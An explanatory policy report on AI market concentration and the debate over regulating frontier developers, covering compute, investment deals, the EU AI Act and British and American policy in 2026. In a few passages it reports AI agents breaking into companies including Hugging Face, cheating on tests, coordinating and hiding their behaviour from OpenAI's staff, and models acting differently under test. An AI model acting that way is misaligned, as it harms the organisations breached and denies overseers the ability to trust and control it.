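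Frontier developers spend enough to bargain with several cloud providers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mainly on Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Both companies own at most a small part of the computing power they use.

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which are "hyperscalers" (operators of the largest data-centre networks), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or about 5 million Nvidia H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented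 abroad. These estimates convert different chips into H100 equivalents by peak speed, so they do not show how well the chips perform in practice.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this compute the leading developers were using for research, training and running their models at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
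| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026. All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Google and Meta use much of their remaining compute to choose which advertisements and posts to show users, and cloud companies rent capacity to thousands of other customers. There are therefore enough chips for more frontier developers, but a newcomer would have to persuade the owners to rent them out, and most owners train their own models.

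### The cost of staying at the frontier

The four largest spenders plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of the money goes to chips and data centres. The table shows his figures alongside July to September results from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and investment.

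| Company | Planned for 2026 | Spent, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | More than $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Three of the four were spending more than they brought in. Their older businesses can support this for a time, whereas a start-up has no search engine or online shop to fall back on if its model fails. Investors will also lend to these large firms. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion with support from chipmakers.

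High fixed costs favour a large developer because it can spread them over more customers. If a model costs $500 million to train, that is 50 cents per user with a billion users, but $50 per user with 10 million. The advantage is smaller than for ordinary software because every answer uses more chips and electricity. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve customers and the other half for research and training.

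A newcomer also has to pay for more than one successful training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments, some of which presumably failed. The computing power needed to compete also keeps rising. OpenAI had about 17 times as much at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, and it has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026.

### Control over data

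Nobody has a good measure of market shares in data. Much of the text used in training comes from the public web, which any developer can copy, although copying it may lead to a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over pirated books. Anthropic could afford the settlement, but one that large would bankrupt most start-ups. Established companies can also pay for permission to use content. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content.

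Other data is harder for outsiders to get. Google has records of what people search for and what they watch on YouTube, Meta has data from Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI has posts on X. Privacy law and promises to users limit what these companies can do with private information, but they still have material that a new developer cannot collect from the web.

A popular chatbot can also give its developer useful data. The developer can see which answers users accept and which they correct, and train its next model on that information where its terms allow. A better model then attracts more users. Even so, smaller rivals have matched or passed OpenAI's models, although OpenAI has around a billion users and has had the most popular chatbot since 2022. Developers can also pay specialists for examples, or train on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Data is therefore probably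 a weaker barrier than compute for general-purpose models, though it may matter more in fields such as medicine, where hospitals hold records that nobody can lawfully copy.

### Investments that return as purchases

The leading independent developers obtained much of their early computing power through deals with cloud companies. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. By then Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google had committed more than $2 billion.

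The staff found terms that went well beyond an ordinary purchase of shares:

- The cloud companies received significant rights to equity and, in some cases, to a share of revenue.
- Some gained a say in the developer's decisions or a degree of exclusivity. Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years.
- The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.
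- The partners shared technical and business information that other companies could not see.

Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $3 billion of it on renting the investor's servers. The cloud company records $3 billion in sales and still owns shares that cost $4 billion. It pays for the chips and electricity, but it gains a large, reliable customer. A smaller cloud company might offer lower prices and still lose the business because it cannot afford a similar investment.

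The FTC's staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for the partners to switch. The report did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal. The partnerships also helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow into strong competitors of Google, which might not have happened if both had needed to build their own data centres first. Both companies have since found additional suppliers, and Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, which owns one of its competitors.

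Chipmakers now also finance their customers. Nvidia's investments in other companies were worth $109.7 billion in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal for Anthropic to lease Google's chips. These arrangements let developers expand sooner, but they also mean a new chipmaker may need to offer finance as well as a good chip.

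### Competition among models

The market for models is more competitive. On LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all held first place at some point between March 2024 and March 2025. Votes reflect style as well as ability, but a secure monopolist would not lose its lead so often. All four companies are well funded, though, so these changes in the lead do not show that a small newcomer could reach first place.

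Open-weight models put pressure on all of these companies, because a free model that is a few months behind the best is good enough for many businesses. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate is based on test scores, which may overstate a model's abilities if its developer prepared it for similar tests, and it leaves out models that companies have not released.

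Chinese developers have been especially important here. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model comparable with OpenAI's o1, about four months after o1's preview release. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. JPMorgan found that Chinese open-weight models now account for a large share of AI use. Their developers achieved this although Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, which suggests that better methods can make up for some of the shortage. Renting American chips in overseas data centres also helps.

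Prices have also fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* found that the price of performance equal to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Some of that drop came from better chips and smaller models. Competition is a likely reason customers received so much of the savings, although even a monopolist might have passed on part of them, and some developers may be charging less than their costs to gain users.

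Recent purchases could weaken this competition by bringing more stages under the same owners. Nvidia has described its purchase of Hugging Face as a way to make AI more open and accessible, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026). As the site's owner, Nvidia could give more prominence to models that run best on its chips. Developers could post their models elsewhere, since anyone can copy the files, but they would lose the convenience of a site that most of their users already know.

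SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a tool that has let programmers choose between models from several developers, raises a similar concern about how models reach customers. SpaceX could now make its own models the default in Cursor or sell them more cheaply there, and rival developers would have less reason to supply a product their competitor owns.

### Where new companies can still enter

Applications are the easiest stage to enter. A small company can rent a model from one developer and switch to another if the price rises, or run an open-weight model itself. It can also improve an open-weight model for a particular job at a small fraction of the cost of training a new one. The main danger is that the developers supplying its models may copy its product.

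New cloud companies have grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX had 3% of the world market, and Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2% each. SpaceX and Anthropic were in Synergy's top ten for the first time. But the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google fell only from 62% to 61% in a year. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit. Some also depend on Nvidia. JPMorgan warned that companies such as CoreWeave could suffer if Nvidia changed how it invests in and lends to its customers.

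Rival chipmakers have had their clearest opportunity in China, where American export controls keep out Nvidia's best products and Beijing encourages companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose to 28%, according to Mediafax's *SUA au încercat să oprească avansul tehnologic al Chinei* (2026). Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers in the data shipped more than they had a year earlier. Elsewhere, newcomers have to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing and memory without that protection.

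Training a new frontier model requires exceptional funding. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it reached the frontier with Grok-3 less than two years later. Its new owner, SpaceX, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and to spend $278 billion on its data centres in Tennessee in 2027.

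## The case for binding duties on frontier developers

Supporters of binding duties argue that frontier developers expose the public to risks that market pressure will not remove. Many follow the reasoning of the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. The incidents of 2026 brought this view new support, including from OpenAI and Anthropic.

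### Why the models are hard to control

The white paper begins with the problem of unexpected capabilities. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular abilities, such as arithmetic or unscrambling words, have sometimes improved abruptly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even without them, nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and its abilities can grow after release. For example, users found that models solved problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model can do more once connected to a search engine.

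Misuse is also hard to prevent once a model is on sale. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wording that gets around the refusals. Stricter refusals also block some legitimate requests, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief.

Finally, capabilities spread through leaks, such as LLaMA's, and because rivals reproduce one another's results. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it, and researchers published an open equivalent of DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 after two years. A regulator therefore has limited time to act on a dangerous ability before many people have it. Rules for hospitals or banks that use AI do little about this, because criminals operate outside sector regulation.

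The white paper accepted that the models of 2023 did not yet seem dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Supporters of binding duties now point to incidents from the summer of 2026. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests "a warning shot". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot always contain their models, but much weaker evidence for Amodei's forecast.

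### Why competition does not fix the problem

A developer does not bear the full cost of a disaster. Economists call the cost that falls on other people an externality. Suppose a developer could delay a release by two months for extra testing and lose $300 million in sales. The tests would halve the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, from 1% to 0.5%. On average they would save society $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), so the delay is worthwhile. But if the developer could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, the tests would save it $100 million on average, and it would do better to release the model at once.

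Competition makes it more expensive for a developer to delay a release for testing. Developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, so a rival that launches during the delay takes some of the most valuable sales. The careful company loses that revenue, but society loses little because customers still get a model. If a law made both companies run the tests, neither would lose customers to the other. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said that companies under competitive pressure might well release products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

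Companies could in theory agree to wait, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. A company that refused to join would also gain from the others' restraint. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him as preferring regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

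*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of such a race between two players, which researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute developed. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the players' uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome, both would rather pause but fear the other will continue. A law with inspections could help by assuring each that the other had stopped. In another outcome, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. A national law can cause this if it binds American developers but not their Chinese competitors.

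The economic argument also depends on risks that nobody can measure well. If the tests in the example cut the chance of disaster by only 0.05 percentage points, they would save society $50 million, which is less than the delay would cost.

### How each duty would work

Supporters usually propose several instruments together, because each gives a public body only some of the five powers.

| Instrument | Powers it supplies | What it lacks |
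|---|---|---|
| Registration | Learn that a model or developer exists | Any check on safety |
| Licensing | Learn that it exists; set a standard; stop or penalise | News of later problems, unless the licence requires reports |
| Safety case | Examine; set a standard | Evidence from outside the company |
| Independent audit | Examine | Power to act on the findings |
| Incident reporting | Be told of incidents | Warning of dangers that have not yet caused an incident |
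| Whistleblower protection | Helps with learning and incident reports | Facts that nobody in the company knows |
| Liability | Penalise, through the courts | Any action before harm occurs |
| Stop order | Stop or penalise | The information needed to use it well |

Registration only requires a developer to notify the regulator, while licensing requires it to get permission to release or develop a model. A licence to release would work like approval of a medicine. A licence to develop could require a company to secure its model weights and assess the risks before a training run, which would address theft and internal use. Anderljung and colleagues cite American precedents: builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. The white paper would reserve licensing for the most dangerous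 activities and warns that applying it to 2023 models might burden developers more than the risks justified.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A frontier developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and support the claim with a trial in which novices using the model did no better than novices using a search engine. If the model did help, the developer would have to show that its safeguards would stop misuse. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer and does not depend on a fixed list of tests. But the developer chooses the evidence, and models can behave differently in tests than in use, so the regulator needs experts who can find flaws in the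 argument.

Amodei wants each company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can audit training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep its client happy. To reduce this conflict of interest, a law could have the regulator appoint the evaluator and collect the fee from the company.

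Incident-reporting rules must specify who reports what. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposes that a developer promptly notify any organisation whose security its model has breached during testing, if the model gained material access to protected systems or confidential information, or altered or destroyed them. This would put the duty on the developer, whereas Britain's cyber bill puts it mainly on the victim. If a company conceals an incident, whistleblower protections can forbid it from dismissing staff who report the incident, override their confidentiality agreements and give them an official to contact.

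Under a negligence standard, a developer is liable for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is liable even if it was careful, so victims need not prove what the company should have done. Amodei favours the negligence standard and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Neither standard can make the company in the earlier example pay more than $20 billion, so he also wants regulation.

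A power to stop a model needs a clear trigger and a way to appeal. Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the British shutdown proposal, would have required the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had seven days to report to Parliament, and the High Court could have awarded compensation. Before restarting, the data centre would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another.

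### Rules for models or rules for companies

Legislators can apply these duties to models above a compute threshold or to companies above a certain revenue or spending. A compute threshold is closer to the source of the danger, but better training methods weaken it. DeepSeek reported that R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

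6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold. The figure covers the base model but not the later training that turned it into R1, which is comparable with OpenAI's o1.

A company-based rule can cover everything a large developer does, including how it stores weights and runs tests, without a new calculation for each model. Covering tests is relevant to the break-ins of 2026, which resulted partly from badly isolated tests. But the rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it could burden a large bank that trained a harmless one.

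Several proposals combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. Anthropic's would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also meet a size threshold, such as $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder. Requiring both spares start-ups and banks, but it also exempts a start-up whose model is dangerous. Lehane wants rules based on capability instead. Those would track the danger most closely, but someone has to test a model to know whether they apply, so a threshold would still be useful as a first filter.

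### The EU AI Act as a working example

The European Union already has a version of this system. Its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The developer must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

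Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against hackers. An open licence does not exempt such a model, as the news site Arab48 (2026) explains. The act as passed in 2024 presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 would be above that threshold but well below California's.

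The duties began to apply in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets out one way to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the EU market and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. On paper the Commission has all five powers, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

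It has used these powers cautiously. In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent two sets of formal questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had occurred in Europe.

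Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty cannot fix that unless developers must also monitor their agents.

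The scope of the duty is also uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that official guidelines define a "serious cybersecurity breach" as one related to the model or its physical infrastructure. Theft of a model's weights fits that definition better than an AI agent's break-in at another company.

Virkkunen said that information requests were the usual first step and that investigations could follow. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge whether the act has made models safer. But American developers have answered the Commission's questions, which supports the argument that a government can regulate foreign companies by controlling access to its market.

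### From transparency to a ban

Transparency laws such as SB 53 are the mildest version of this position. Anthropic supported them in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought transparency was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Outside experts would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

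OpenAI published a narrower plan the same month. It proposed compulsory federal tests before release but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could release the model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Of the five powers, the government would have the power to examine a model but not to stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also found that OpenAI's listed duties must be carried out in sequence and depend on prerequisites the list leaves out. For instance, someone must write a standard before an auditor can check a model against it.

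After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for faster action. On 9 September Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He said that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also wanted governments to set shared safety tests to determine when development should slow or stop.

In July, employees at several developers signed a letter asking for tools to "pace" AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted their companies to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, rather than pause now.

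Amodei's September essay turned that idea into a plan: evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. The legislation would also regulate the overall pace of frontier development.

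A speed limit on AI development would be hard to enforce from outside. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles capped by arms-control treaties, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access to the company's systems. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports and audits but doubts they will have much effect if companies can satisfy the wording of a law without being candid.

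Other supporters of regulation distrust the companies' role in designing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to having the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that would hold back smaller ones. Anthropic's proposals would also burden Anthropic, since Amodei opposes broad preemption of stricter state laws and any weakening of liability.

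The strictest of these proposals, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make developing superintelligence a crime in Britain. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Large suppliers of compute would have to record who received it, how much and, if known, for what purpose.

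The ban would affect ordinary development long before anyone built a superintelligence. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in certain AI skills, including hacking and manipulating people. If a developer's work materially improved such a skill, a court would presume a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. A conviction for recklessness would also require proof that the developer had not responded reasonably to that risk. Defenders use the same hacking skills to find flaws in their own systems, so the bill could delay useful security tools as well as dangerous ones. The bill would also prohibit AI systems from doing AI research to a substantial extent unless people had specified or approved the work before each important stage.

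### Supervising a small number of companies

These duties are more practical because the industry is concentrated. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to affect no more than 15 companies, and Lehane would limit safety duties to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". A regulator with 100 technical specialists, about as many as Britain's AISI employs, could assign six or seven to each of 15 companies. If the number of models grows as forecasters expect, supervising companies will also be easier than assessing every model from scratch. A register of compute customers could start with the five hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute.

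Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers that fall within the rules. They also warn that a regulator without enough expertise would depend on the companies for information, and recommend rotating its staff and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry.

Supervision of the leading companies would not cover every dangerous model. Open-weight models with similar capabilities follow within months, and some of their developers are in China. But inspectors who saw the leading models early would have some warning of what people could soon do with models outside the inspectors' control.

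## The case for existing law and voluntary cooperation

Opponents of new duties on frontier developers mostly accept that AI can do serious harm. They think existing laws cover most of that harm, and governments can learn about new models by working with the companies that make them. Rishi Sunak's government took this position in its 2023 white paper, and the Trump administration takes a more sweeping version. Trade groups, think-tank writers and some academics support parts of the case, sometimes for conflicting reasons.

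### Regulating uses

The harm a model does depends on what people do with it. A wrong answer that would be a nuisance in a pub quiz may be fatal in a hospital. Someone inspecting the base model would have to guess at its uses. A medicines regulator has experience judging how often a diagnostic test can fail before it does more harm than good, and it can demand clinical evidence from the manufacturer. Regulators of lending and employment have similar experience in their own fields, and their rules already cover AI.

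The Trump administration has applied this approach to hacking. Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The order creates no new offence, since breaking into computers was already a crime.

Existing law can reach developers too. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that many laws already apply to AI tools as consumer products. One example is copyright, where some scholars doubt that the American "fair use" exception covers generative AI, because these systems reduce the value of artists' work. But the paper also calls for new laws with narrower definitions of AI.

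In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, distinguishes two meanings of "regulating uses." Prosecutors can punish fraud after it happens under existing law, or legislators can require companies to complete assessments before they use AI for certain purposes, as Colorado did in its original AI Act. Ball sees some place for the second kind of law, but objects that it adds procedures to an often long list of existing legal obligations.

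He also thinks that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful share of the costs they impose on others. Punishing a criminal who misuses a model does not do that. Ball opposes using injury lawsuits for this purpose, but other supporters of existing law rely on them heavily.

### Early rules and a changing technology

A legislator who writes a technical rule early has to guess which features of the technology will matter. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives the compute threshold as an example. Such thresholds suited a period when developers improved models mainly through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The thresholds become less effective as developers rely more on other methods.

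One of those methods is to let a model do more computation while it answers, as reasoning models do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, suggests that the law may therefore need to focus more on capabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then lets it spend a hundred times longer on each hard problem. It may then solve problems that a larger model cannot, but a rule that applies above 10^26 training operations still would not cover it, because its training total has not changed.

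Legislators may take years to amend a rule that no longer works. Dr Trein, quoted in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, said the EU had built a system so heavy and politically costly that it was already hard to adjust to new evidence. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Chisholm points out that Brussels has delayed parts of its AI Act.

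Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argued in 2024 that more targeted international research into specific AI risks should come before regulation. He thought existing AI rules often lacked both a sound theory and proper enforcement, according to Lawfare's *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research*.

These arguments lead to different conclusions about state laws. The Exeter study presents states as useful places to test rules that others can copy, a view shared by Utah's Doug Fiefia. The Trump administration is more concerned about the cost of compliance and wants to override many state laws. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* describes the June 2026 order as building on the president's earlier order against such laws.

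Uncertainty is a better argument against detailed technical standards than against simple duties to notify or report, which depend less on forecasts and give the government information it can use later. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, calls its version of this approach "radical optionality". It recommends policies that make AI meaningfully safer with little harm to innovation, so that governments can still make good decisions when they know more.

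Waiting for better evidence could also continue indefinitely. When *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* appeared in February 2025, Britain's promised frontier AI bill seemed weeks away. Twenty-two months later, the government had still not published it.

### Access through cooperation

A law can entitle a regulator to documents, but it cannot easily make a company's engineers helpful. When a company receives a legal demand, its lawyers may send only what the law requires. A company that trusts a testing body can lend it an unfinished model and explain any odd results. Voluntary testing can also start at once, without waiting for a legislature to create a regulator.

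British governments of both parties have relied on this kind of cooperation. AISI is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also shows what a company can offer voluntarily. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study what its agents had done. METR found that hundreds of agents had coordinated and tried to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's staff, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. A regulator with only the company's press statement would have known much less.

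The drawback is that a company can withdraw its help. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI without explanation before the White House's September request interrupted testing. When AISI regained access in October, a reporter asked Narayan, the AI minister, how long it would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* adds that he was very confident of being able to test the latest generation.

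Britain has little to bargain with apart from its market and AISI's expertise. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the country's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The paper concludes that Britain can buy the capacity to test models but cannot on its own secure continued access to American ones.

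In Washington, even voluntary testing divided the administration and its allies. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing compulsory.

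The cancelled draft would have allowed 90 days for review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had taken the full 90 days, officials would have been reviewing about six models at a time. The order Trump signed on 2 June has a 30-day limit, which would reduce that number to about two. The public may still wait longer than 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that a company's trusted partners normally receive the model next.

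Fenwick also points out that the federal government is an important customer for many of these companies, which gives them another reason, besides the Fable suspension, to accept a voluntary review. It is therefore hard to tell how much access they would give if they had nothing to fear from refusing.

Frazier and Rozenshtein support a voluntary review but think it needs settled rules. They warned in May that the alternative would be "regulation that's indiscriminate and panicked later". Seventeen days after their article appeared, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that took Fable 5 off the market. The letter somewhat supports their warning, although by then Trump had signed the voluntary order and officials had only started working out how it would operate.

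### Growth, China and delayed releases

Trump explained the cancelled ceremony by saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". A company that submits a model for review releases it later than a competitor that does not, and the American government cannot make a Chinese competitor wait. Supporters of this argument therefore see even a short delay as a risk to national security.

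Trade groups claim that preemption would save money, and businesses also fear that rules will slow growth by discouraging investment. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed Narayan's plans for handling AI incidents but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, said that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, had raised data costs for European companies by 20% relative to American ones. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that he also wanted to suspend the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.

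The argument is stronger for Britain than for the EU. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that strict British rules could deny people useful technology without reducing global risks much. Britain's market is smaller, so a developer is less likely to change its model worldwide to satisfy a British regulator and may sell it elsewhere first. The study still favours some regulation of frontier developers and suggests aligning it with the EU's requirements, so that companies already complying with those would have little extra work.

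The best evidence on lost access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in Britain and the EU with that in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay. The study has not been through formal peer review.

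| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the highest-ranked model | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

Across both markets, the researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 (82%) to regulation, although other factors may have contributed. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. These judgements are uncertain because outsiders cannot see how a company made its decision. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for late releases, and they have an interest in doing so.

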